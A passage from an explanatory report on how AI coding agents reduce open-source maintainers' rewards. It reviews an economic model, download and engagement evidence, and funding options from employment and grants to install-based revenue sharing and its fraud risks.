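People who sell programming courses have had similar losses. Josh Comeau told Learner that his latest course drew a third as many enrolments as his previous launches. A course takes him about two years to make, so he has to decide whether to start the next one without knowing whether it will have an audience. A developer in the model likewise pays Φ before learning what her project is worth.

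The reward can also be a job. A few months before interviewing at the Financial Times, Learner released a free program that shows the path water takes downstream through rivers. He credits its success with helping him get hired. An agent that installed the program for someone would have increased its downloads but probably not his reputation.

### Packages that six models recommended

The January version of the paper has no experiment, but Learner describes a later experiment with six coding models. Downloads increased greatly for packages that the models often recommended, but the engagement that usually sustains maintainers did not increase to match. The experiment is closer to a test of the mechanism than Tailwind's figures are, because it covers many packages and identifies the ones that AI models often recommend.

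The recommendations may not have caused the gap, because models tend to recommend packages that are already doing well, and those might have gained downloads anyway. Learner doesn't say how large the increases were or how the researchers measured engagement.

Downloads and public interest also diverge for reasons unrelated to recommendations. *ADK Arena* (2026) compared toolkits for building AI agents and found that Anthropic's had 103.8 million downloads a month but only about 3,300 GitHub stars, while MetaGPT had 67,500 stars and 42,000 downloads a month. Other packages install Anthropic's toolkit automatically, whereas researchers star MetaGPT and copy it for experiments. For some newer toolkits with many downloads and few stars, the study cites automated builds and companies whose developers rarely star a supplier's package.

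Evidence from an earlier kind of AI shows a smaller gap between use and engagement. *Generative AI and Market Structure in Open-Source Software* (Batikas, 2026) studied GitHub Copilot when it only completed code as people typed. Copilot fully supported Python but not R, another language for data analysis, and in October 2021 access expanded from under 5,000 people to about 100,000 in a month. Batikas compared 1,351 packages available in both languages over 36 months and found that Copilot increased downloads of the Python versions by 10.3% and forks by 2.6%.

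Engagement therefore grew more slowly than use but didn't fall. This is consistent with the model, because a programmer with autocomplete still chooses packages and reads about them. Copilot in 2021 was closer to the case in which only developers use AI and the reward per user stays the same. An agent that does the whole job could have a different effect.

Batikas also found evidence that AI tools favor packages that are already popular. The economic model leaves this out, because it assumes that AI users choose among packages as everyone else does. When Batikas asked models similar to Copilot to complete real import statements, they suggested the quarter of packages with the most dependents 2.33 times as often. After Copilot arrived, only that quarter gained significantly more new dependents. Dependence became slightly more concentrated, as if 28 of 961 equally popular packages had disappeared.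 Batikas found a similar shift when comparing Rust with Haskell, and no effect when he pretended that Copilot had arrived a year earlier. If agents share this preference, a good new package will attract fewer users than its quality deserves, and developers will have even less reason to start one.

### Maintainers who don't need an audience

Maintainers depend much less on users' attention if an employer pays them or if they need the package themselves. Koren and colleagues cite a 2024 survey's estimate that organisations contribute $7.7 billion a year to open source, mostly through employees' work.

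The model can include rewards that don't depend on how people use a package. If half of the reward is of this kind and AI users contribute nothing to the other half, 70% AI use reduces the reward by 35% instead of 70%. Developers then start 32% fewer projects and share 35% fewer packages, but users are 14% better off than before AI. In the main version of the model, the number of shared packages approaches zero as AI use approaches 100%. If a fifth of the reward doesn't depend on how people use packages, at least a fifth of the packages survive.

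Even this version assumes that the reward grows with the number of users, which isn't true of someone who maintains the date package for her own job. Suppose she gains a fixed benefit b from keeping it public, for example because other people sometimes fix its bugs. Her sharing cost is then effectively τ − b. If b were half of τ for every developer, there would be twice as many shared packages both before and after AI, so the number would still fall by 70%. But if b is larger than τ, she will share the package even if nobody else uses it, and the model's forecast doesn't apply to her. The forecast's accuracy therefore depends on how many maintainers are in that position, which nobody seems to have measured.

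Some packages also received little attention from users to begin with. Learner reports that the Financial Times's app relies on more than 2,000 other packages, and its developers almost certainly have not read the documentation for all of them. Koren and colleagues acknowledge that the effect could differ between these hidden components and the packages that people choose themselves. In its commentary on the paper, Hackaday says the size of the effect is unclear and expects projects in JavaScript, Python and web development to be affected first.

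### If agents make upkeep and development cheaper

The number of shared packages depends on the ratio of π to τ. In the model, AI can reduce π but τ stays fixed, although agents can also help with documentation, tests and bug fixes. apenwarr (2026), in *Web Summit Vancouver 2026*, argues that AI has begun to give back to open source by finding bugs and writing fixes, and that reviewing those fixes may soon be the bottleneck.

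If τ fell by 70% along with the reward, the number of shared packages wouldn't change. In the earlier example, a maintainer would earn 30 cents per user but spend only $3,000 on sharing, so she would still need 10,000 users. But developers would start 70% fewer projects and would have to share a larger proportion of them to keep the total at 50, so average quality would fall by 33%. The higher productivity from AI would exactly offset this, leaving users as well off as before, because θ and γ both happen to be 3. With θ = 4, users would be 11% worse off.

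The January paper is inconsistent about how τ, the cost of sharing, affects entry. Its discussion states that entry rises with τ because only better packages survive, but its equation gives a negative effect whenever γ is greater than σ, as the model requires. With these values, a 10% rise in τ reduces entry by about 1.2%. The equation is right, because higher sharing costs leave fewer packages to build on, which makes new projects more expensive. Lower upkeep costs therefore increase both entry and sharing.

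It isn't clear that τ is falling overall. Agents do much of the upkeep for some maintainers, while others spend their evenings on agents' pull requests and vulnerability reports. The time spent on these submissions also grows with a package's popularity, whereas τ is the same for every package in the model. Suppose each user, direct or not, reduces the maintainer's reward by a tenth of what a direct user originally brought in. When 70% of users switch to AI, her net reward per user falls by 78%, from 0.9 to 0.2, and the number of shared packages falls by the same percentage.

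The model also keeps κ, the cost of labour, fixed. Koren and colleagues argue that people still design the software and oversee the work even when agents write much of the code. But an agent that turns months of work into days reduces the labour needed for each project. By the formula for m, labour costs would have to fall by about 84% to bring entry back to its earlier level. This seems possible for small packages, and Cloudflare needed only a week for its first version of vinext. The number of shared packages would remain down 70%, because it doesn't depend on the cost of development. However, developers would choose the best of many more projects, and average quality would be 49% higher than before AI, so users would be about as well off as they were.

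### More users and more productive agents

The model has a fixed number of users, so each new AI user is someone who has stopped using packages directly. In reality, agents also bring in people who couldn't build software before. Suppose a package has 100 direct users and 233 newcomers start using it through AI. AI use is then 70% of the total, but the maintainer still has all 100 direct users. A high share of AI use therefore doesn't by itself show that maintainers' rewards have fallen. Tailwind's documentation traffic is better evidence because the number of visits fell.

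The conclusion that users end up worse off also depends on how much AI helps them. Koren and colleagues assume θ is greater than σ, meaning people switch between using packages directly and using them through AI more readily than they switch between packages. For a given share of AI use, a high θ implies a modest gain in productivity, since people will switch for a small improvement. The field experiments on which they based their value for θ found gains of 26–56%, but those experiments predate the latest agents.

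With 70% AI use and all other values unchanged, users are better off if AI raises u above about 2.2 instead of the 1.49 in the main case. Even then, developers would share 70% fewer packages and start about 70% fewer projects. The prediction of fewer packages is therefore more robust than the prediction that users are worse off. The model also ignores what users pay for their agents. Rich Harris, who created the web framework Svelte, told Learner that it has become normal to pay $100 or $200 a month to develop software, whereas the tools used to be free.

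### New projects so far

The number of new packages on npm and PyPI rose sharply in early 2026, the opposite of what the model predicts for widespread AI use. The version in which only developers use AI doesn't predict this rise either, since it forecasts more projects but no more shared packages. By the model's formula, more sharing means that τ has fallen faster than π or that there are more direct users. Staltz dates the change on npm to January 2026 and attributes it to AI tools that had become good at producing working code. That explanation fits a fall in the cost of building and sharing packages better than a rise in the reward for doing so.

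The increase doesn't refute the model, which compares conditions before AI with those after everyone has adjusted, and doesn't specify how long the adjustment takes. People may still be publishing in the hope of finding an audience, even if users have stopped reading documentation. Registries also accept packages that nobody uses, but in the model, developers never share such packages. Staltz's count of packages with at least 100 weekly downloads, which roughly tripled, is therefore more relevant than the total, though automated downloads can inflate it.

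*The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) used longer records, with up to 129 observations for each registry, to estimate how the trend shifted after a given date. Its estimates for new packages differ in sign across PyPI, RubyGems and the Rust registry crates.io, so there is no common rise or fall. The method also can't separate the effect of AI from that of anything else that changed at about the same time.

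Zhang and colleagues found that the number of human contributors stayed steady in projects with agents. This doesn't contradict the model either, because the largest effect in the model is that people start fewer projects. A maintainer who loses half her income may also keep a package going for years because other people rely on it, and then decide not to write another.

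## Paying for open source when agents are the users

If agents bring maintainers fewer customers and less recognition, developers will need another incentive to publish software. Koren and colleagues conclude that sustaining open source at its present scale would require major changes in how maintainers are paid. Organisations already spend billions of dollars a year on open source, but very little of it goes directly to independent maintainers.

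### What organisations contribute now

The $7.7 billion estimate in the previous section comes from the *2024 Open Source Software Funding Report* (Boysel, Nagle and colleagues, 2024). Its survey drew 501 responses, 159 of them detailed enough to put a dollar value on the organisation's contributions. Those 159 organisations contributed $1.7 billion a year, 86% of it as employees' working time. The median contribution was about $346,000 in labour, or four full-time developers, and $175,000 in money.

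The survey had attracted unusually large contributors, so multiplying these figures by the number of contributing organisations would have given too high a total. The result would have been over $225 billion, roughly what all US software developers earn in wages. The researchers corrected for this using public commits made from company email addresses. They counted 21,399 organisations with at least five such commits a year and valued labour at $45 an hour. Other assumptions about wages and the number of organisations give totals from $2.9 billion to $10.1 billion. The estimate also depends heavily on a few answers, since one respondent reported $622 million of labour, 43% of the sample's total.

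Most of the money in the survey goes to people and organisations that companies hire or join. *Understanding the State of Open Source Funding in 2024* (Carter and Woodward, 2024) breaks down $162 million of direct payments. Contractors received 57%, foundations, projects and communities 37%, and maintainers 4%, or about $6.5 million. Some contractors may also be maintainers, but an independent maintainer like the date package's author probably receives little of this money.

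### Where the figure of $8.8 trillion comes from

Campaigns for more funding often cite a much larger number, from a 2024 working paper by Hoffmann, Nagle and Zhou. They estimated what it would cost to replace widely used open source software, in two ways:

supply value = sum of the cost of rewriting each package once

demand value = sum of (the cost of rewriting each package × the number of companies that use it).

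Suppose the date package would cost $20,000 to rewrite and 50,000 companies use it. It adds $20,000 to the supply value and $1 billion to the demand value.

According to The Decoder, one dataset covered open source code in companies' products and another covered code on their websites. The researchers estimated the cost of rewriting the code with a standard formula based mainly on the amount of code. The supply value was $4.15 billion and the demand value was $8.8 trillion, compared with global software spending of $3.4 trillion in 2020.

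The $8.8 trillion is a cost that companies avoid, so it isn't money they have available to spend. It is also based on the assumption that without open source, 50,000 companies would each write their own date package. Whitacre (2024), in *Questioning "The Value of Open Source Software"*, objects that one company would write it and sell it to the others. He points to an appendix in which the researchers assume this instead and get $177 million, about 1/50,000 as much. Whitacre was working for Sentry, a software company that funds maintainers, so he had no obvious reason to prefer a low figure.

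Counting code also leaves out maintenance and non-technical work, according to *A Toolkit for Measuring the Impacts of Public Funding on Open Source* (2024). If agents made every package 90% cheaper to rewrite, both values would fall by 90%, even though the packages would be just as useful and maintainers would still have to answer vulnerability reports.

### Six ways to pay

| Method | Who pays | Who decides | What earns money | Likely effect of agents |
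|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employment | Companies | Managers | Work the company needs | Private changes become cheaper than contributing |
| Donations | Individuals and companies | Each donor | Being known to donors | Fewer users see requests for money |
| Grants | Governments and foundations | Staff or experts | An agreed piece of work | More security work competes for funds |
| Paid products | Customers | Customers | Support or extra features | Fewer users discover the product |
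| Usage fees | Heavy users of a registry | The registry | Hosting and delivery | More traffic to charge for |
| Revenue sharing | AI companies | Usually a formula | Measured use by agents | Maintainers earn from users who never visit |

Usage fees mostly pay for registries' servers and staff. A maintainer can't easily charge for each installation, because the licence lets anyone copy the package and offer it for free.

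Companies that employ maintainers say they benefit. In the survey by Boysel and Lawson, organisations reported $3.60 of benefit for each dollar spent on code contributions and $4.80 for each dollar spent on foundation membership. These are respondents' own estimates, and the Linux Foundation, which published them, is itself a membership organisation. In a separate model, the top 100 contributing organisations invested $3.9 billion from 2018 to 2025 and received $23.2 billion in benefits. If returns are anywhere near that high, companies have a reason to employ maintainers even if no one reads the documentation.

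A maintainer employed by one company can lose funding if that company changes its mind. The maintainers of pgBackRest, a backup tool for the PostgreSQL database, warned that they couldn't continue with a single sponsor. Six companies, including AWS and Supabase, then agreed to fund the work together, according to OSS Funded's *Issue #9* (2026).

### Donations and paid products

By July 2026, GitHub Sponsors, which lets people and companies pay maintainers directly, had raised more than $100 million since it began in 2019 (Mitchell, 2026, *GitHub Sponsors tops USD $100 million for open source*). The first $10 million took nearly two years and the latest took five months, according to GitHub's *$100 million for open source*. Donations sped up while agents were spreading, which is some evidence against the fear that agents will sharply reduce them. Companies may explain much of the growth. They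 supplied nearly 40% of the money in 2022, and their average sponsorship was almost 15 times an individual's.

Most recipients still get small amounts. At the latest rate, the programme pays about $24 million a year, an average of roughly $340 for each of the 70,000 maintainers and organisations that GitHub says it supports. A few maintainers earn enough to work on their projects full time, so most of the others must receive less than this average.

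*Mapping GitHub Sponsorships* (Hiltz and Ghaleb, 2026) found far fewer current recipients than GitHub's total. Its sample had 40,549 accounts that only gave money, 7,343 that only received it and 1,256 that did both. The sample missed one-off gifts because they disappear from the public count of sponsors after payment. GitHub's total may also include people who no longer receive anything.

A company can also use a list of its dependencies to decide where to donate. In an earlier Maintainer Month, GitHub's *Thank you to our maintainers* announced $500,000 for more than 900 maintainers of GitHub's own dependencies, about $550 each. This method works well when agents choose the packages, because the list includes ones that no employee has heard of. But GitHub paid only maintainers who had signed up for Sponsors. In October 2026 Sentry raised its annual open source budget from $750,000 to $1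 million (Miricioiu, *We just gave a million dollars to Open Source maintainers*, 2026). The money goes to maintainers, foundations and critical dependencies (Linuxiac, *Sentry Pledges $1 Million to Open Source Maintainers*, 2026).

Agents most threaten paid products that customers find through documentation, as Tailwind's customers did. Big companies often buy through formal purchasing instead, and they accounted for more than 69% of spending on open source services in 2022, according to a market report cited by Koren and colleagues. Agents may even increase sales of security products. *Issue #10* (2026) of the newsletter OSS Funded describes SecureBuild, which sells subscriptions to secured versions of open source software and passes most of the revenue to the maintainers. SecureBuild's customers want help with the growing number of known vulnerabilities.

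The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security requirements for digital products, could add to that demand. OpenSSF argues that manufacturers should remain liable and should support open source projects with money and engineers instead of leaving maintainers to do the checking. If an agent put the date package into a smart thermostat, the thermostat's maker would be responsible for the package's security. It could pay the maintainer to help, but it could also check the code itself or have an agent replace the package.

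### Grants from governments and foundations

Germany's Sovereign Tech Fund signs contracts for specific maintenance work. Each contract is worth at least €50,000, with no upper limit, and lasts 6 to 24 months. According to OSS Funded's *Issue #8* (2026), the fund is putting more than €1.2 million over 2026 and 2027 into KDE, which makes desktop software for Linux. Other grants have fewer conditions. FLOSS/fund, for example, gave $50,000 to F-Droid, a repository of open source Android apps, to use as it saw fit.

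Foundations can also combine small contributions into salaries. OSS Funded reports that the PHP Foundation raised $730,534 from 536 sponsors and donors in 2025 and paid 11 contract developers. That is at most about $66,000 each, yet the foundation helped write roughly 42% of the changes to PHP's core. A project that everyone in a language uses can attract hundreds of donors, but a date package that developers use only through other packages probably can't.

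### What AI companies gave in 2026

The Python Software Foundation, the Linux Foundation (2026), the Apache Software Foundation (2026) and the Rust Foundation (2026) each announced a gift they had received.

| Month | Giver | Recipient | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | Anthropic | Python Software Foundation | $1.5 million over two years |
| March | Anthropic, AWS, GitHub, Google, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI | Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF | $12.5 million |
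| April | Anthropic | Apache Software Foundation | $1.5 million |
| June | OpenAI | Rust Foundation | $600,000, including membership |

Together these come to $16.1 million, or about 0.2% of the $7.7 billion that organisations contribute in a year. The list isn't complete, and some of the money covers more than one year.

Most of this money is for security. AWS, which supplied $2.5 million of the March grants, describes them as a response to a surge in vulnerability reports produced with AI. The donors are therefore helping to pay for work that their own products create. Alpha-Omega had already made more than 70 grants worth over $20 million. But Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior Linux kernel developer, said in the March announcement that grants alone wouldn't solve the problem AI tools were causing for security teams. He expected OpenSSF's help with sorting reports to do more.

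The Python Software Foundation plans to spend Anthropic's gift on protecting PyPI users from attacks and on core work, such as employing developers and running PyPI. Willison (2026) recalls in *Anthropic invests $1.5 million in the Python Software Foundation* that the foundation had withdrawn an application for a US government science grant the previous October. OpenAI's gift to the Rust Foundation supports maintainers and came with a board seat, which went to Predrag Gruevski, an OpenAI employee who has long maintained a Rust tool. One seat doesn't give OpenAI control, but a foundation that relied on a few AI companies for most of its income might find it harder to oppose them.

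AI companies also give maintainers free tools. In February, Anthropic offered six months of its $200-a-month Claude Max plan to maintainers of projects with at least 5,000 GitHub stars or a million npm downloads (Willison 2026, *Codex for Open Source*). OpenAI followed in March with six months of ChatGPT Pro, credits for using its models in other programs, and a security tool for selected projects (The Decoder, *OpenAI offers open-source maintainers six months of free ChatGPT Pro and Codex*). Six months of either subscription would cost a maintainer $1,200 at list price. A free subscription would help someone like Miguel de Icaza, who pays for AI reviews of SwiftTerm himself, but it wouldn't pay for his time, and he would have to start paying for the reviews again after six months.

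IBM and Red Hat made the largest pledge of the year, committing $5 billion and more than 20,000 engineers to Project Lightwell. The project uses AI to help companies secure the open source software they run, so the pledge isn't mainly a gift to maintainers. It works out to up to $250,000 per engineer, and much of it is probably staff costs. Maintainers will benefit to the extent that those engineers send finished fixes back to their projects.

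### Whether money changes maintenance

*Measuring the Invisible* (Domenech Burin, 2026) provides the best evidence on larger grants. It studied four of the 187 projects in the Sovereign Tech Fund's portfolio: PyPI, curl, Fortran and RubyGems. It used the records of similar unfunded projects to estimate how each funded one would have developed without the money. Funding significantly increased commits, new and merged pull requests, and new issues. It had no significant effect on the number of releases, contributors or closed issues.

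Domenech Burin concludes that existing developers did more work with the funding, but that it didn't attract new developers or clear the backlog faster. That seems a fair reading, but four projects are too few to rule out modest effects on the other measures. They were also the fund's oldest projects and had different aims. Curl's contract covered 122 known bugs, while PyPI's was mainly for new features. Domenech Burin works for the agency that runs the fund, so the null results are more convincing than the positive ones.

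Small donations seem to do less. *Who, What, Why and How?*, a 2021 study of GitHub Sponsors, found that sponsorship increased developers' commits only briefly, and that developers took part in fewer discussions afterwards. *Public-private funding models in open source software development* (2024) reviewed earlier studies and found conflicting results. In some, donations led maintainers to answer issues faster and do more maintenance work, but another found a trivial effect overall. A small effect isn't surprising if most recipients get a few hundred dollars a year, which buys very few hours of a programmer's time.

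Commit counts are also becoming a worse measure of what a grant achieves, because maintainers can now use agents to produce many commits. Funders would learn more by measuring how long users wait for an answer or a security fix.

### Paying maintainers by measured use

Revenue sharing would replace the income that maintainers lose when users stop visiting. An AI company would record which packages its agents install and set aside part of its revenue for their maintainers, much as music streaming services pay for songs:

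payment to a package = pool × its recorded installs / all recorded installs.

Suppose an AI company earns $10 billion a year from coding agents and sets aside 1%, or $100 million. If its agents make 10 billion installs, that comes to one cent per install. The date package, with 20 million installs, would receive $200,000. The pool would be about four times what GitHub Sponsors now pays in a year, but only 1.3% of what organisations already contribute.

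The payment per install depends heavily on what the company counts. If the same $100 million were divided among the roughly 10 trillion downloads that all registries handle in a year, a package with a million downloads a week would earn $520 a year instead of $520,000.

The main problem is fraud. At a cent per install, anyone who can fake an install for less than a cent makes a profit. Because the pool is fixed, each fake also reduces the payment for everyone else. If faking an install costs a tenth of a cent, cheats can profit until the payment has fallen to a tenth of a cent too. That happens at 100 billion installs, 90 billion of them fake, and the real packages then share only $10 million. In general,

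share left for real packages = cost of a fake install / payment per install without fakes.

A payment formula based on public download counts would fail quickly, because a simple script can download a package thousands of times for almost nothing. The tea.xyz spam shows that people will publish useless packages on a huge scale for a much less certain reward than such a formula would offer.

### Safeguards against faked use

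An AI company could count only the installs that its own agents make for paying customers, and let an outside auditor check the logs. Cheats would then have to pay for real agent tasks, but they could still profit. If a task cost $1 and installed 300 of their own packages, it would earn $3 at a cent per install. If the company also counted every repeated download during testing, a task like the online shop's, with 3,900 downloads, would earn $39. An auditor can confirm that an install happened but can't easily tell whether anyone needed it. The auditor would also see which software customers use, and would have to keep the logs confidential.

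Capping payouts per account would limit fraud much better than capping them per package, because a cheat can publish more packages. The company selling the agents could divide 1% of each customer's payments among the packages that customer's agents use. A $200 monthly subscription would then provide $2 a month for maintainers, however many installs the agents made. Nobody could profit by faking installs through an account they paid for, though they could still use stolen accounts.

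Even honest maintainers might change their packages to earn more under a formula. One could split the date package into ten smaller packages to collect ten payments. The formula would also keep paying a maintainer whose package is finished, while paying little to one with a difficult security problem and fewer users. If the agent copied a function instead of installing the package, the function's author would get nothing. A fixed pool at least gives the AI company no reason to prefer copying, whereas with a fee for each install, it could save money by having its agents write more code themselves.

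Experts can avoid many of these problems by deciding which projects need money, because they can reject an obviously useless package and support an important one with few installs. But their time is limited, and they may favour projects and people they already know. The Sovereign Tech Fund's 187 projects are a tiny part of the ecosystem.

Funders can also pay for completed work, such as a security fix or a year of answering reports. This ties the money more closely to maintenance, but someone has to check the work. If a funder paid for each closed issue or merged pull request, a maintainer could have agents invent small problems and fix them. The curl contract avoided some of this risk by naming known bugs.

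It is probably safest to combine a formula with expert judgment. The formula, with account caps, could send small payments to many packages, while experts spend part of the pool on urgent work. No AI company seems to have tried this on a large scale, so nobody knows how much cheating would remain or how much the checks would cost.

### Packages that each method misses

The online shop's developer lists 20 packages, but the program installs 300, so donors who look only at the list will miss the other 280. Employers and customers will probably miss them too, because small packages deep in the dependency chain rarely have a product to sell or a well-known name. Some maintainers can't receive donations through GitHub Sponsors, which operates in only 103 regions.

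Grants miss small packages for a different reason. A maintainer who needs two weekends a year to keep the date package working doesn't need a €50,000 contract, and applying for one could take longer than the work. A foundation could group many such packages into one grant, if it knew which ones needed help.

A threshold of 5,000 stars is a poor way to identify hidden dependencies, because few people star a package they never see. Anthropic also accepts a million npm downloads, which would include many of these packages, but a similar Python or C library would still need the stars. OpenAI lets important projects apply even if they don't meet all its criteria, but this helps only if their maintainers hear about the offer.

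Paying for all 300 installed packages would get money to the deepest dependencies on npm. But if every install paid the same, a ten-line function would earn as much as a web framework, and developers would have a reason to add their own tiny packages to everything they publish. Paying only the 20 listed packages and asking each to pass a fifth of what it receives to its own dependencies would avoid this, but a package three levels below the list would receive less than 1% of the original payment.

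Some important software would hardly appear in the count. For example, if an agent installs a Windows application that includes its own copy of curl's library, the agent wouldn't record an install of curl.
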